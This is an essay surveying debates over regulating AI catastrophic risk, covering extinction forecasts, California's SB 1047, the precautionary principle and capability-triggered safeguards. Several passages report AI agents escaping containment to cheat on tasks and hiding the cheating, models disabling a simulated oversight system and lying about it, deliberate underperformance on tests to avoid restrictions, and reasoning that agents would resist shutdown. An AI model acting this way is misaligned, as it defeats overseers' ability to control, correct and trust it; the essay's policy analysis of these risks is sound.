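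A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to wipe out humanity, but they have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the computing done by the human brain, but even if their estimates are right, they don't show whether people could control such an AI.

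That leaves personal judgement, which people might trust if it came from forecasters with good records. But a forecast about 2100 takes decades to score, and nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of extinction. Skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI. Ordinary scoring also barely registers exaggeration of very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousand times over. Yet if the two answered different sets of questions on events of every likelihood, the better forecaster would need about 100 million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring the other under the logarithmic rule, a common way of grading forecasts. For a minimum forecast of ε, the number needed grows roughly as

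N ≈ 1/ε⁴,

which is 100 million when ε is 0.01.

This number depends heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answer the same questions, luck affects them alike, and roughly a thousand questions are then enough if each concerns an event with a true chance below 1%. Researchers could hold such a contest on earthquakes and aircraft accidents. It would identify people who habitually exaggerate small risks, but it wouldn't show who understands AI, so the lack of a reference class is the stronger objection.

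Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic scoring rule also encourages higher estimates, because it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens. A forecaster who is unsure between 0.01% and 1% is safer choosing a number near the top of that range.

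### What the forecasters said, and how they did

The most elaborate exercise Narayanan and Kapoor know of is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. For months, AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on other questions, tried to change one another's minds. They gave these probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

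| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The two medians differ by a factor of eight. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others. A 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts drew answers from 2,778 AI researchers. The median estimate was a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise that series of surveys because the researchers who reply may not be typical of those invited. They also see no reason why averaging many guesses would correct a bias that most of the guessers share.

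Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check, and the tournament's participants underestimated it. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Researchers in one AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In the survey a year later, that date was 2047.

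These errors support the view that forecasts about AI are unreliable, but not the suspicion that they err towards alarm, at least about AI's abilities. They also count against Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to trust superforecasters over AI experts if one must trust either, since the superforecasters did worse on the mathematics question. However, forecasters who underestimated AI's progress did not necessarily underestimate the risk of extinction, because someone could greatly raise their forecast of AI's mathematical ability and still think people would keep control of AI.

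Narayanan and Kapoor do think forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects can be useful, as long as the outcome being forecast is meaningful. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that figure, but only because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams, which they thought were weak evidence of whether AI could do people's jobs.

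### Deciding without a number

Aryeh Englander, a researcher who commented on their essay, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is necessary or that it is unnecessary. A government that declines to use a probability must still adopt or reject a rule, and either decision makes more sense at some probabilities than at others.

A simple calculation shows how. Suppose a safety rule costs C and would cut the chance of a disaster by a fraction r, and the disaster would cost L. On expected cost alone, the rule is worth having if the chance of the disaster without it, p, is high enough:

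p > C / (r × L).

If a rule costs $2 billion and would cut the chance of a $2 trillion disaster by a tenth, it breaks even if the chance without the rule is 1%. A legislature that rejects the rule because of its cost is acting as though the chance were lower than that, even if no legislator mentions a percentage.

Narayanan and Kapoor give two answers. First, they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom, so they oppose a restriction when the arguments for and against it are evenly balanced. Second, they doubt that anyone knows r. A rule that keeps powerful AI in a few hands might make disaster more likely, in which case r is negative and no value of p justifies the rule. The second answer is a stronger objection to a ban on open models than to a duty to report accidents, which could hardly increase the danger.

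They still want governments to act, by choosing policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, including a negligible one. Englander accepted this but asked that the policies also work if the risk is high, which is harder. Reporting rules and research funding would help even if the risk is negligible, but neither would stop a company from training a model it could not control.

### Resilience instead of restriction

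Narayanan and Kapoor developed their position in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread through society slowly and that people can remain in control of it. They don't mean that it is trivial, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They call a risk speculative when further research might show that the true risk is zero. For example, in early 2025 astronomers put the chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%, and further measurements then ruled out an impact. Narayanan and Kapoor also count catastrophic misalignment as speculative, meaning that an AI system does enormous damage by pursuing aims its makers did not intend. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no amount of observation now would show that it can't happen.

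They also expect ordinary business caution to remove badly behaved systems early. For example, a robot that steals paperclips because its owner told it to fetch some quickly would go back for redesign long before anyone gave it an important job. A more recent incident somewhat weakens this argument. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) recounts that in July 2026, swarms of autonomous agents created by OpenAI hacked into another company's systems. Earlier checks had not prevented a leading company's AI from causing harm, though the harm was far from catastrophic.

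Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their latest statement, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), uses computer security as its model. When worms began to spread across the internet and teenagers brought down major websites, governments did not restrict access to computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and tested software automatically. Tools that find flaws far faster than any unaided person have been free to download for years, and defenders have made good use of them.

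For AI, this would mean helping schools, hospitals and power grids find and fix their weaknesses. For biological attacks, it would mean screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

They want stronger evidence for more extraordinary measures. They consider a measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people because of harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens companies for what criminals might do with their products, or bypasses the normal legislative process. They don't rule such measures out. They regard American controls on exporting advanced chips as modest, and think voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. But they expect openly available models to catch up within months, so a restriction would have to become increasingly severe to keep working.

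"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that resilience has drawbacks. It requires many agencies to cooperate and legislatures to provide money, and the paper concedes that the US federal government is poor at both. The paper also accepts that encouraging open models, which it argues would help society cope with AI if it is a normal technology, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Its preference for resilience therefore depends partly on its own judgement that such a system is unlikely, but it gives no probability.

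### Strict rules for present harms

Other critics of extinction talk want more regulation now. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) describe one such group, "critical AI scholars", who study surveillance, the exploitation of workers and racial bias. The paper's example is the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems even when engineers can build them. Oldenburg and Papyshev credit these scholars' ideas with influencing the EU's AI Act, but also find some of the scholars pessimistic about whether reform can work.

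Narayanan and Kapoor share much of this concern. They write that if AI is a normal technology, discrimination, job losses and concentrated power become far more important than catastrophe. A review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell notes that their case against restrictive rules does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. But some critics reject their framework as well. In November 2026, Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in education, gave a talk titled *Refusing "Normal Technology"* for a California State University series on AI in education (Watters, 2026).

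DAIR and its allies would accept that strong rules need strong evidence and say that the evidence exists. Others dispute that it does. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at Stanford University, who said there had been no "massive evidence of issues in AI discrimination". Part of the difficulty is that some bias is hard to measure. Casper and colleagues note that developers can train a language model to stop making openly hostile remarks about a group, but that subtler biases in how it describes people persist and are harder to detect. Requiring proof can therefore delay rules on existing harms as well as potential ones.

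The critics who want immediate rules also suspect the motives of companies that warn of extinction. Barrett calls the warnings "a misdirection play". Whether talk of future danger takes attention away from present harm is a separate, empirical question.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California came close to enacting a law to prevent harms that no AI model had yet caused. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February. The Assembly passed it in August by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

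The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million, along with some expensive adaptations of them. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that included tests. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, add safeguards, and withhold the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The bill also required yearly compliance audits by outside auditors and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours.

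Some parts of the bill came close to what supporters of harm-based regulation wanted. It excluded harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is a rough test of marginal risk. This might have excluded harm from a model that guided a novice through scattered public facts. The bill reserved the largest fines for violations that caused death, injury or loss of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The limit for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and the limit for later ones was 30%. For a model just above the threshold, these limits were about $10 million and $30 million.

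Opponents of California's AI bill included Google, the open-source organisation Mozilla and eight Democratic members of Congress from the state, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). One of the eight, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, supported regulation against "demonstrable risks to public safety" in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), but said that the bill concentrated on hypothetical risks and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. She added that there were no standard tests yet for whether a model could cause critical harm, so developers would be liable under guidance that did not exist. She also feared that companies would stop releasing open models if they had to answer for other people's misuse.

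Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who co-wrote the September paper, argued that a "kill switch" would further discourage university students and researchers, who already had far less data and computing power than large companies (CalChamber 2024). Lofgren similarly argued that entrepreneurs would not build a product on a model that its developer could turn off at any time. The bill as passed limited the shutdown duty to models and copies under the developer's control, which excluded copies that other people had downloaded. LeCun and Ng opposed the bill because it regulated the technology instead of its applications. An industry coalition made the same complaint in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), saying that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse".

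Supporters of the bill thought its opponents had exaggerated. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it did not require a licence or government permission before training. In *Setting the Record Straight*, written for Encode Justice, a youth organisation that co-sponsored the bill, Gandhi found it surprising that members of a Congress deadlocked on AI would obstruct a state that was acting. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, responded to the demand that the law regulate uses by arguing that nobody could enforce limits on what people did with a dangerous model once they had it.

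Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that cost and computing power are poor guides to risk. He warned that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so, and that it would therefore give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a model and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

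His point about size was sound. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but the bill kept the $100 million minimum for newly trained models, so the agency could not have extended the rules to a dangerous model that cost less to train. But covering more models would have addressed that gap better than a veto, which left all of them outside the bill's rules. His objection about use fits a model that screens loan applications better than one that helps someone make a weapon, because the second can do harm even if no company deploys it in a high-risk setting.

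Newsom agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and called for proactive guardrails, but he wanted them to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and capabilities. He had signed more than a dozen bills in the preceding month on what he called specific, known risks. Wiener responded, according to Legal Dive, that the veto left companies that are building a powerful technology facing "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

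On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted leading experts to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), preceded a narrower state law later that year. The report still called for evidence but defined it broadly, to include modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as well as observed harm. By that definition, a successful attack on a practice network could justify a rule before anyone had attacked a real one.

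## The case for acting before a danger is demonstrated

Advocates of precaution would act before an AI system has succeeded in an attack, even one on a practice network. They think that some harms from AI could be permanent, and that governments move too slowly to depend on a warning. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) give the fullest joint statement of this view in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 25-author paper that Science published in May 2024. Like LeCun, they thought that AI systems of the time lacked important abilities, and they did not claim to know how long developing them would take. But they drew the opposite conclusion from this uncertainty, writing that "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation".

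### Harm that cannot be undone

Aviation regulators could learn from the Comet because they could ground it, but Bengio, Hinton and colleagues fear a mistake that nobody could correct afterwards. A company might train an autonomous agent to score well on a measure that leaves out things people care about, and the agent could end up pursuing something its makers did not intend. If it were good enough at hacking and planning, it might copy itself to servers around the world, as computer worms do, or plant flaws in software it helps to write and exploit them later. Switching off the original would then achieve little. People could also lose control gradually, if companies and armies cut back on human checks to keep up with competitors until they could no longer take back the work they had handed to AI systems.

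Repetition makes even a small chance of permanent harm serious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new frontier model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 100 models does so is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If people can recover from an AI disaster, they can use what they learn to make the remaining models safer, but extinction would rule that out. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly argues that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if the harm is severe enough.

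### Why the evidence arrives late

Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting too long. The report takes no side because it makes no policy recommendations. It traces the dilemma to four causes, all of which would affect the flaw-finding model.

The science is immature, so the company can't predict everything the model will be able to do, and the model's test scores may not match what it does in real use. The company also knows more than the government about the training data and internal test results, and it may have stronger models that it hasn't released. Its incentive to be careful is weak, because much of the harm from a break-in falls on the victims, while a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Finally, the best models improve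 from month to month, while major laws usually take years to pass.

Waiting alone would not remove some of these causes. A company, for example, has no more reason to disclose its internal tests next year than this year. But the speed of change also counts against early rules. Several governments based duties on the computing power used in training, and developers then found that they could improve a model by letting it use more computing power while answering.

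Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) reports on a 6 October interview in which Hinton said governments have perhaps only one or two years to prepare regulation and safety tests if AI keeps improving quickly and begins to help develop its successors.

### Waiting for a clear sign

*‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reports on a later interview with Hinton. Casper and colleagues also mention Chernobyl, and warn that a long run without accidents can make engineers complacent. The space shuttle Challenger's nine successful missions led engineers to neglect safety warnings before it broke apart in 1986. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because even if every flight had a 28% chance of disaster, there would still be a 5% chance of completing nine without one.

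Engineers had found damage to the shuttle's rubber seals after earlier flights, so they had evidence of the danger before anyone died. The example therefore supports taking near misses seriously more than it supports acting without evidence.

Protecting the ozone layer is a better example of acting on a prediction. In 1974 two chemists predicted that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States banned most spray cans containing these gases in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. But chemists could test the relevant reactions in a laboratory, and nobody has an equally reliable theory of how advanced AI will behave.

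Some AI incidents have already served as warnings. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given on 23 September 2026, reported that agents built by leading companies had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. None of this was a catastrophe, which weakens the argument that the first clear demonstration may be the disaster itself. But the next incident may not be as mild, and Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot" in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026).

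### Biases in the evidence

Casper and colleagues doubt that waiting would give governments unbiased evidence of the risks, because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing an account of the decisions that led to it. Researchers also tend to study what they can measure easily, and sometimes measure the wrong thing. One review of tests for whether AI systems are harmless found that many of them mostly measured the systems' general capability.

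Who does the research also matters. AI researchers come disproportionately from a few countries, and Western work on fairness concentrates on race and gender, so it can miss discrimination by caste or religion in India. A study of 100 influential machine-learning papers found that they stressed performance far more than ethical principles or users' rights. Another study found that a large majority of the computer science professors it examined had at some point worked for or taken money from a large technology company.

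Casper and colleagues apply this last criticism to the September 2024 proposal for evidence-based policy. Five of its 17 authors, including Meta's vice-president of AI research, had company ties that the original version did not disclose. The authors later added a note that some had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the companies. One of the 17, Dawn Song, had also co-written the paper with Bengio and Hinton, so the two camps overlap.

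Some of these biases could instead make the evidence overstate the danger. LeCun and others accuse AI companies of exaggerating it.

Casper and colleagues compare Zoe Lofgren's 2024 letter against SB 1047 with two older statements, inviting readers to guess which is which. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer, an opponent of climate regulation, called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who turned against the industry's tactics and wrote, "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay."

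By 1965, however, large studies had already linked smoking to lung cancer, and the tobacco industry was disputing that evidence. People who ask for evidence of an AI catastrophe are not explaining away deaths that have already happened. The comparison with tobacco is a good reason to ask who gains from delay, but it does little to show that the danger from AI is real.

### Rules that produce evidence

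Casper and colleagues think thin evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule, such as a ban on releasing some kind of model. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules can produce the missing evidence. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule.

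They therefore defend compute thresholds for some purposes, while agreeing that compute is a poor measure of danger. A threshold that catches a harmless model does less harm if the developer only has to fill in a registration form than if the model is banned and people lose a useful product.

They also point out that companies have a legal reason not to write dangers down. Lawyers warn them that an engineer's email about a design flaw can help the other side in court, and Ford's internal communications counted against it in *Grimshaw v. Ford*, decided on appeal in 1981. If the law requires every developer to document risks, developers can no longer protect themselves by staying silent, and a court can compare one developer's precautions with those of its competitors.

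Casper and colleagues list 15 objectives of this kind. The table shows eight of them, with their findings on seven governments (Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US) as of February 2025.

| Objective | In place | Partly in place or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute to study AI risks | Canada, EU, South Korea, UK, US | Brazil, China |
| Registration of frontier models | China, EU, South Korea | US |
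| Risk assessments by the developer | EU, South Korea | Brazil, China |
| Risk assessments by an independent third party | None | China, EU, South Korea |
| Monitoring reports after release | EU | None |
| Protection for whistleblowers | China, EU | None |
| Reports of serious incidents | EU | Brazil |
| Power for courts to compare developers' documents | None | None |

The EU had nine of the 15 fully in place, while Canada, the UK and the US had one each. Since then, according to Bengio and colleagues, China, the EU and the US have begun introducing measures that generate evidence, such as safety evaluations and incident reporting.

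These duties might burden developers, but Casper and colleagues reply that leading companies have already promised to carry out the most demanding ones. The duties might also produce information that persuades policymakers to regulate more strictly, which they say is how evidence-based policy should work. Their programme does less for people who mainly fear a permanent disaster, because incidents are reported only after they happen.

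### The precautionary principle

One justification for acting earlier is the precautionary principle, which became prominent through environmental law. It has weak and strong forms. Under the weak form in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when serious or irreversible damage threatens. A government must still weigh the costs. A requirement to register frontier models would easily meet this standard.

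Strong forms of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something risky, and forbid the activity until they have shown it is safe. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners issued in 1998, shifts the burden in this way. Bengio proposed something close to this at the Security Council, saying that developers must show independent experts that a system is "safe to train and safe to deploy".

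Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Strict testing of medicines keeps dangerous drugs off the market, but some patients die waiting for drugs that would have saved them. Likewise, training the flaw-finding model might help criminals, but forbidding it might leave hospitals with flaws that engineers could have repaired. Nobody can prove either choice safe, so the principle rules out both. Sunstein thought people get an answer from it only by focusing on one vivid risk and overlooking the others.

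One reply is to reserve the principle for catastrophes. Sunstein himself accepts precaution against some catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate, provided regulators also count the costs and dangers of the precaution. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner set out conditions for choosing the option with the least bad worst case. People must lack reliable probabilities, the other options must have unacceptable worst cases, and people must care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. The threat must also be realistic, because otherwise any imagined catastrophe would justify a ban.

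Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can estimate the chance of extinction. They use this argument to oppose restrictions, but it also helps to establish the first of these conditions. The condition about gains is harder to meet, because Bengio, Hinton and colleagues themselves say that AI could help cure diseases and raise living standards. A society that gave up advanced AI would lose a great deal if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

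The philosopher Daniel Steel offers another reply in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). He requires the principle to be consistent, meaning that it must not also forbid the precaution it recommends. A duty to guard the flaw-finder against theft passes this test because guarding it creates no comparable danger. A worldwide ban might fail the test if nuclear powers enforced it against one another, because enforcement could create such a danger.

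Bengio, Hinton and colleagues also avoid part of Sunstein's objection by asking for less than proof of safety. They want developers to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system's risks stay within limits the government has set. Aviation and medical-device companies already do this. A regulator can then compare the risks of allowing a system with the risks of restricting it and accept some of either, which the strong precautionary principle rules out.

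### From reporting duties to a ban

A government needs little evidence to justify a reporting duty. It need only show that companies hold useful information it lacks, and that collecting the information would cost little. Requiring approval before release takes more evidence. Huxiu reports that in his October interview Hinton favoured a system like the one for new medicines in the United States, in which a company must present evidence of safety for independent assessment before selling its product. He did not expect anyone to halt AI, and thought it too valuable to give up. In September he had joined calls to slow its development, Wood (2026) reports in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*. He also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. Bengio wants licences and compulsory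 liability insurance as well.

To justify requiring approval, a government needs evidence that some models could do great harm and a way to identify those models. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues concede that tests can reveal dangerous abilities but "cannot reliably rule them out". If regulators demand a convincing case for safety and nobody can make one, the approval system becomes a ban, and if they accept weak cases, it becomes a formality. The paper's partial answer is that developers can more easily show that a system is safe when its abilities are limited, so strict standards would mainly affect the most capable models.

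In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue for a ban because of the same weakness in testing. They think a sufficiently capable agent that plans over long periods has an incentive to deceive people and resist their control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this. They would therefore forbid developers to build such agents and tightly control the resources needed to do so. Bengio, a co-author, supports both licences for most frontier AI and a ban on this kind.

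Others want to prohibit superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group, starts from the premise that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe" (MIRI blog, 2026). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose legal bans on dangerous research and several ways to check that countries comply. They believe the agreement would work technically if governments adopted it now. They acknowledge, however, that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist.

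Miotti (2026) makes a similar proposal in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in the magazine Persuasion. He argues that no technical method in sight would keep people in control of superintelligence, and that governments could still enforce a ban. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, with machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. The largest data centres use as much power as a small city, and satellites can see them. Member countries would prohibit superintelligence at home and use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation to deter others. Miotti wants governments to act soon because better algorithms and chips may make superintelligence much cheaper to build and harder to detect.

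That last point also counts against a permanent ban, since monitoring would have to become more intrusive each year to stay effective. Miotti is encouraged that nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, but several countries have acquired them since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. If a single superintelligent system could cause a catastrophe, a treaty with that record would not be enough. A ban therefore needs evidence that companies could build superintelligence, that nobody could control it, that inspectors could find violations, and that enforcing the ban would be less dangerous than having no ban.

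### Observation, extrapolation and theory

The case for early action rests partly on observations, although critics often call it speculative. In 2026, AI agents violated their instructions by attacking outside computers. In laboratory studies that Bengio and colleagues describe, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. Some models scored lower than usual on ability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. Miotti quotes the head of the US National Security Agency, General Joshua Rudd, as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours.

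Other premises are extrapolated from trends. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of the tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They also judged that agents could not yet work alone for as long as a loss of control would require. The trend is good evidence that agents are becoming able to work alone for longer, but it doesn't establish that they will use that ability to escape control.

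The rest is theory. An agent can't achieve its goal if it is switched off, so an agent that can foresee being switched off has a reason to prevent it, whatever its goal is. Hinton's warning about harmful subgoals rests on this kind of reasoning. The laboratory results fit the theory, but they come from artificial situations. Bengio and colleagues find too little evidence to say whether such behaviour would develop into a real loss of control, and no one has observed a permanent loss of control.

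The observed premises are enough to justify testing and reporting duties, but a ban on superintelligence also depends on the theoretical ones. Wood reports that Hinton himself calls the risk of losing control significant but says experts are guessing at the odds.

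## The case for rules triggered by tested capabilities

People who disagree about the odds of an AI catastrophe may still agree on what a company must do if a test shows that its model has a particular dangerous ability. Holden Karnofsky set out this position in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, the company must have safeguards Y in place. If they aren't ready, it delays release or development until they are.

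Karnofsky presents if-then commitments as a compromise. People who expect dangerous models next year will expect the commitments to bring in strong safeguards soon, while people who think such models are decades away, or impossible, will expect companies to have to do little more than some testing. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, who want governments to act early, also recommended if-then commitments in their paper in Science.

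### From a threat to a decision

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could advise people on making chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and very few of them want to. A sufficiently capable model would give expert advice to anyone with access to it.

The company or regulator begins with a threat scenario, then works out which ability a model would need for the scenario to happen. In Karnofsky's example, the attacker has a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. The model must be able to guide this person well enough to give the attack a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%.

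The next step is to design a test. Testers can't run the ideal experiment, in which novices would try to make and release a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without. They could instead give volunteers laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless substitute. They could also have a human expert stand in for a future model and advise the volunteers by chat, to learn which steps people most need help with. The easiest and most common method is to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. This is better at ruling out a danger than at establishing one, because a model that answers badly is unlikely to replace an expert, but one that answers well may still be a poor guide to laboratory work.

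The threshold is the test result at which the company must act. Karnofsky suggests setting it some way below the dangerous ability, because a model may do better later with different prompts, more training or extra tools.

A model that crosses the threshold must have two safeguards. One must reliably prevent determined users from getting the dangerous advice, and the other must make it highly unlikely that terrorists obtain the model's weights. A company can check the first by having testers try to "jailbreak" the model, which means finding prompts that get around its refusals. The second is necessary because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

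Finally, the company decides whether to release the model. Karnofsky says that a company that can't provide both safeguards should not release the model or even store it, which probably means pausing development once tests show that the threshold is near. He is less sure what to do about open models. Some dangers might justify better security at a company that keeps its weights private, but not justify giving up the benefits of publishing weights.

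### Measuring ability instead of risk

A government could limit risk itself rather than capabilities. British nuclear regulators, for example, treat a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Koessler and colleagues consider such risk thresholds better in principle than capability thresholds. A limit stated in deaths or dollars lets a regulator treat cyberattacks and biological attacks consistently, and lets companies find the cheapest way to meet it.

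Choosing the limit is hard, however. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Estimating whether an AI model meets the limit is harder still. There are few past incidents to learn from, and companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence about potential attackers. A company that has to keep its estimate under a limit also has an incentive to underestimate the risk.

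Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies first use rough risk estimates to choose a capability threshold, and then rely mainly on that threshold when they decide about a particular model. They complained in 2024 that companies were skipping the first step, asking whether an ability could lead to great harm but paying little attention to how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict if good defences would stop most attackers anyway.

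Two years later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that capability thresholds were still being used in place of limits on risk. Some companies treat a threshold as a point at which to stop, and others as a point at which to adopt stricter safeguards. Companies often leave no safety margin, and they rarely explain how to judge a model that poses several risks, each acceptable on its own. In aviation, a government agency sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, whereas AI companies mostly set their own thresholds.

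### A cyberattack threshold, with its numbers

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose minimum thresholds that all companies could share. In their cyberattack test, a model must take over a simulated corporate network in 32 steps, using at most 100 million tokens per attempt. A model crosses the lowest threshold when its rate of complete takeovers is distinguishable from zero. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, failed in all ten attempts. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten and Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten.

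Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, to avoid relying on one lucky attempt. But with their method, the lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds even once, so a single success is enough to meet the requirement. Whether a model meets it therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row (0.95¹⁰), but only an 8% chance of failing 50 times in a row.

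They also estimate how much damage such a model could do. For each of ten kinds of attack, the added damage per year is

added damage = q × N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts per year without AI, q is the proportion by which AI increases that number, P is the chance that one of the extra attempts succeeds, and h is the damage from each success. For ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment, the figures for Mythos Preview are

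0.10 × 50,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion.

The ten kinds total $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model online. Most of the inputs are guesses, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly damage from all cybercrime without AI | $500 billion | A published estimate with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion |
| Attempts and damage per success for each kind of attack | 50,000 and $4 million for ransomware against large companies | Guesses, adjusted so that the ten kinds add up to $500 billion |
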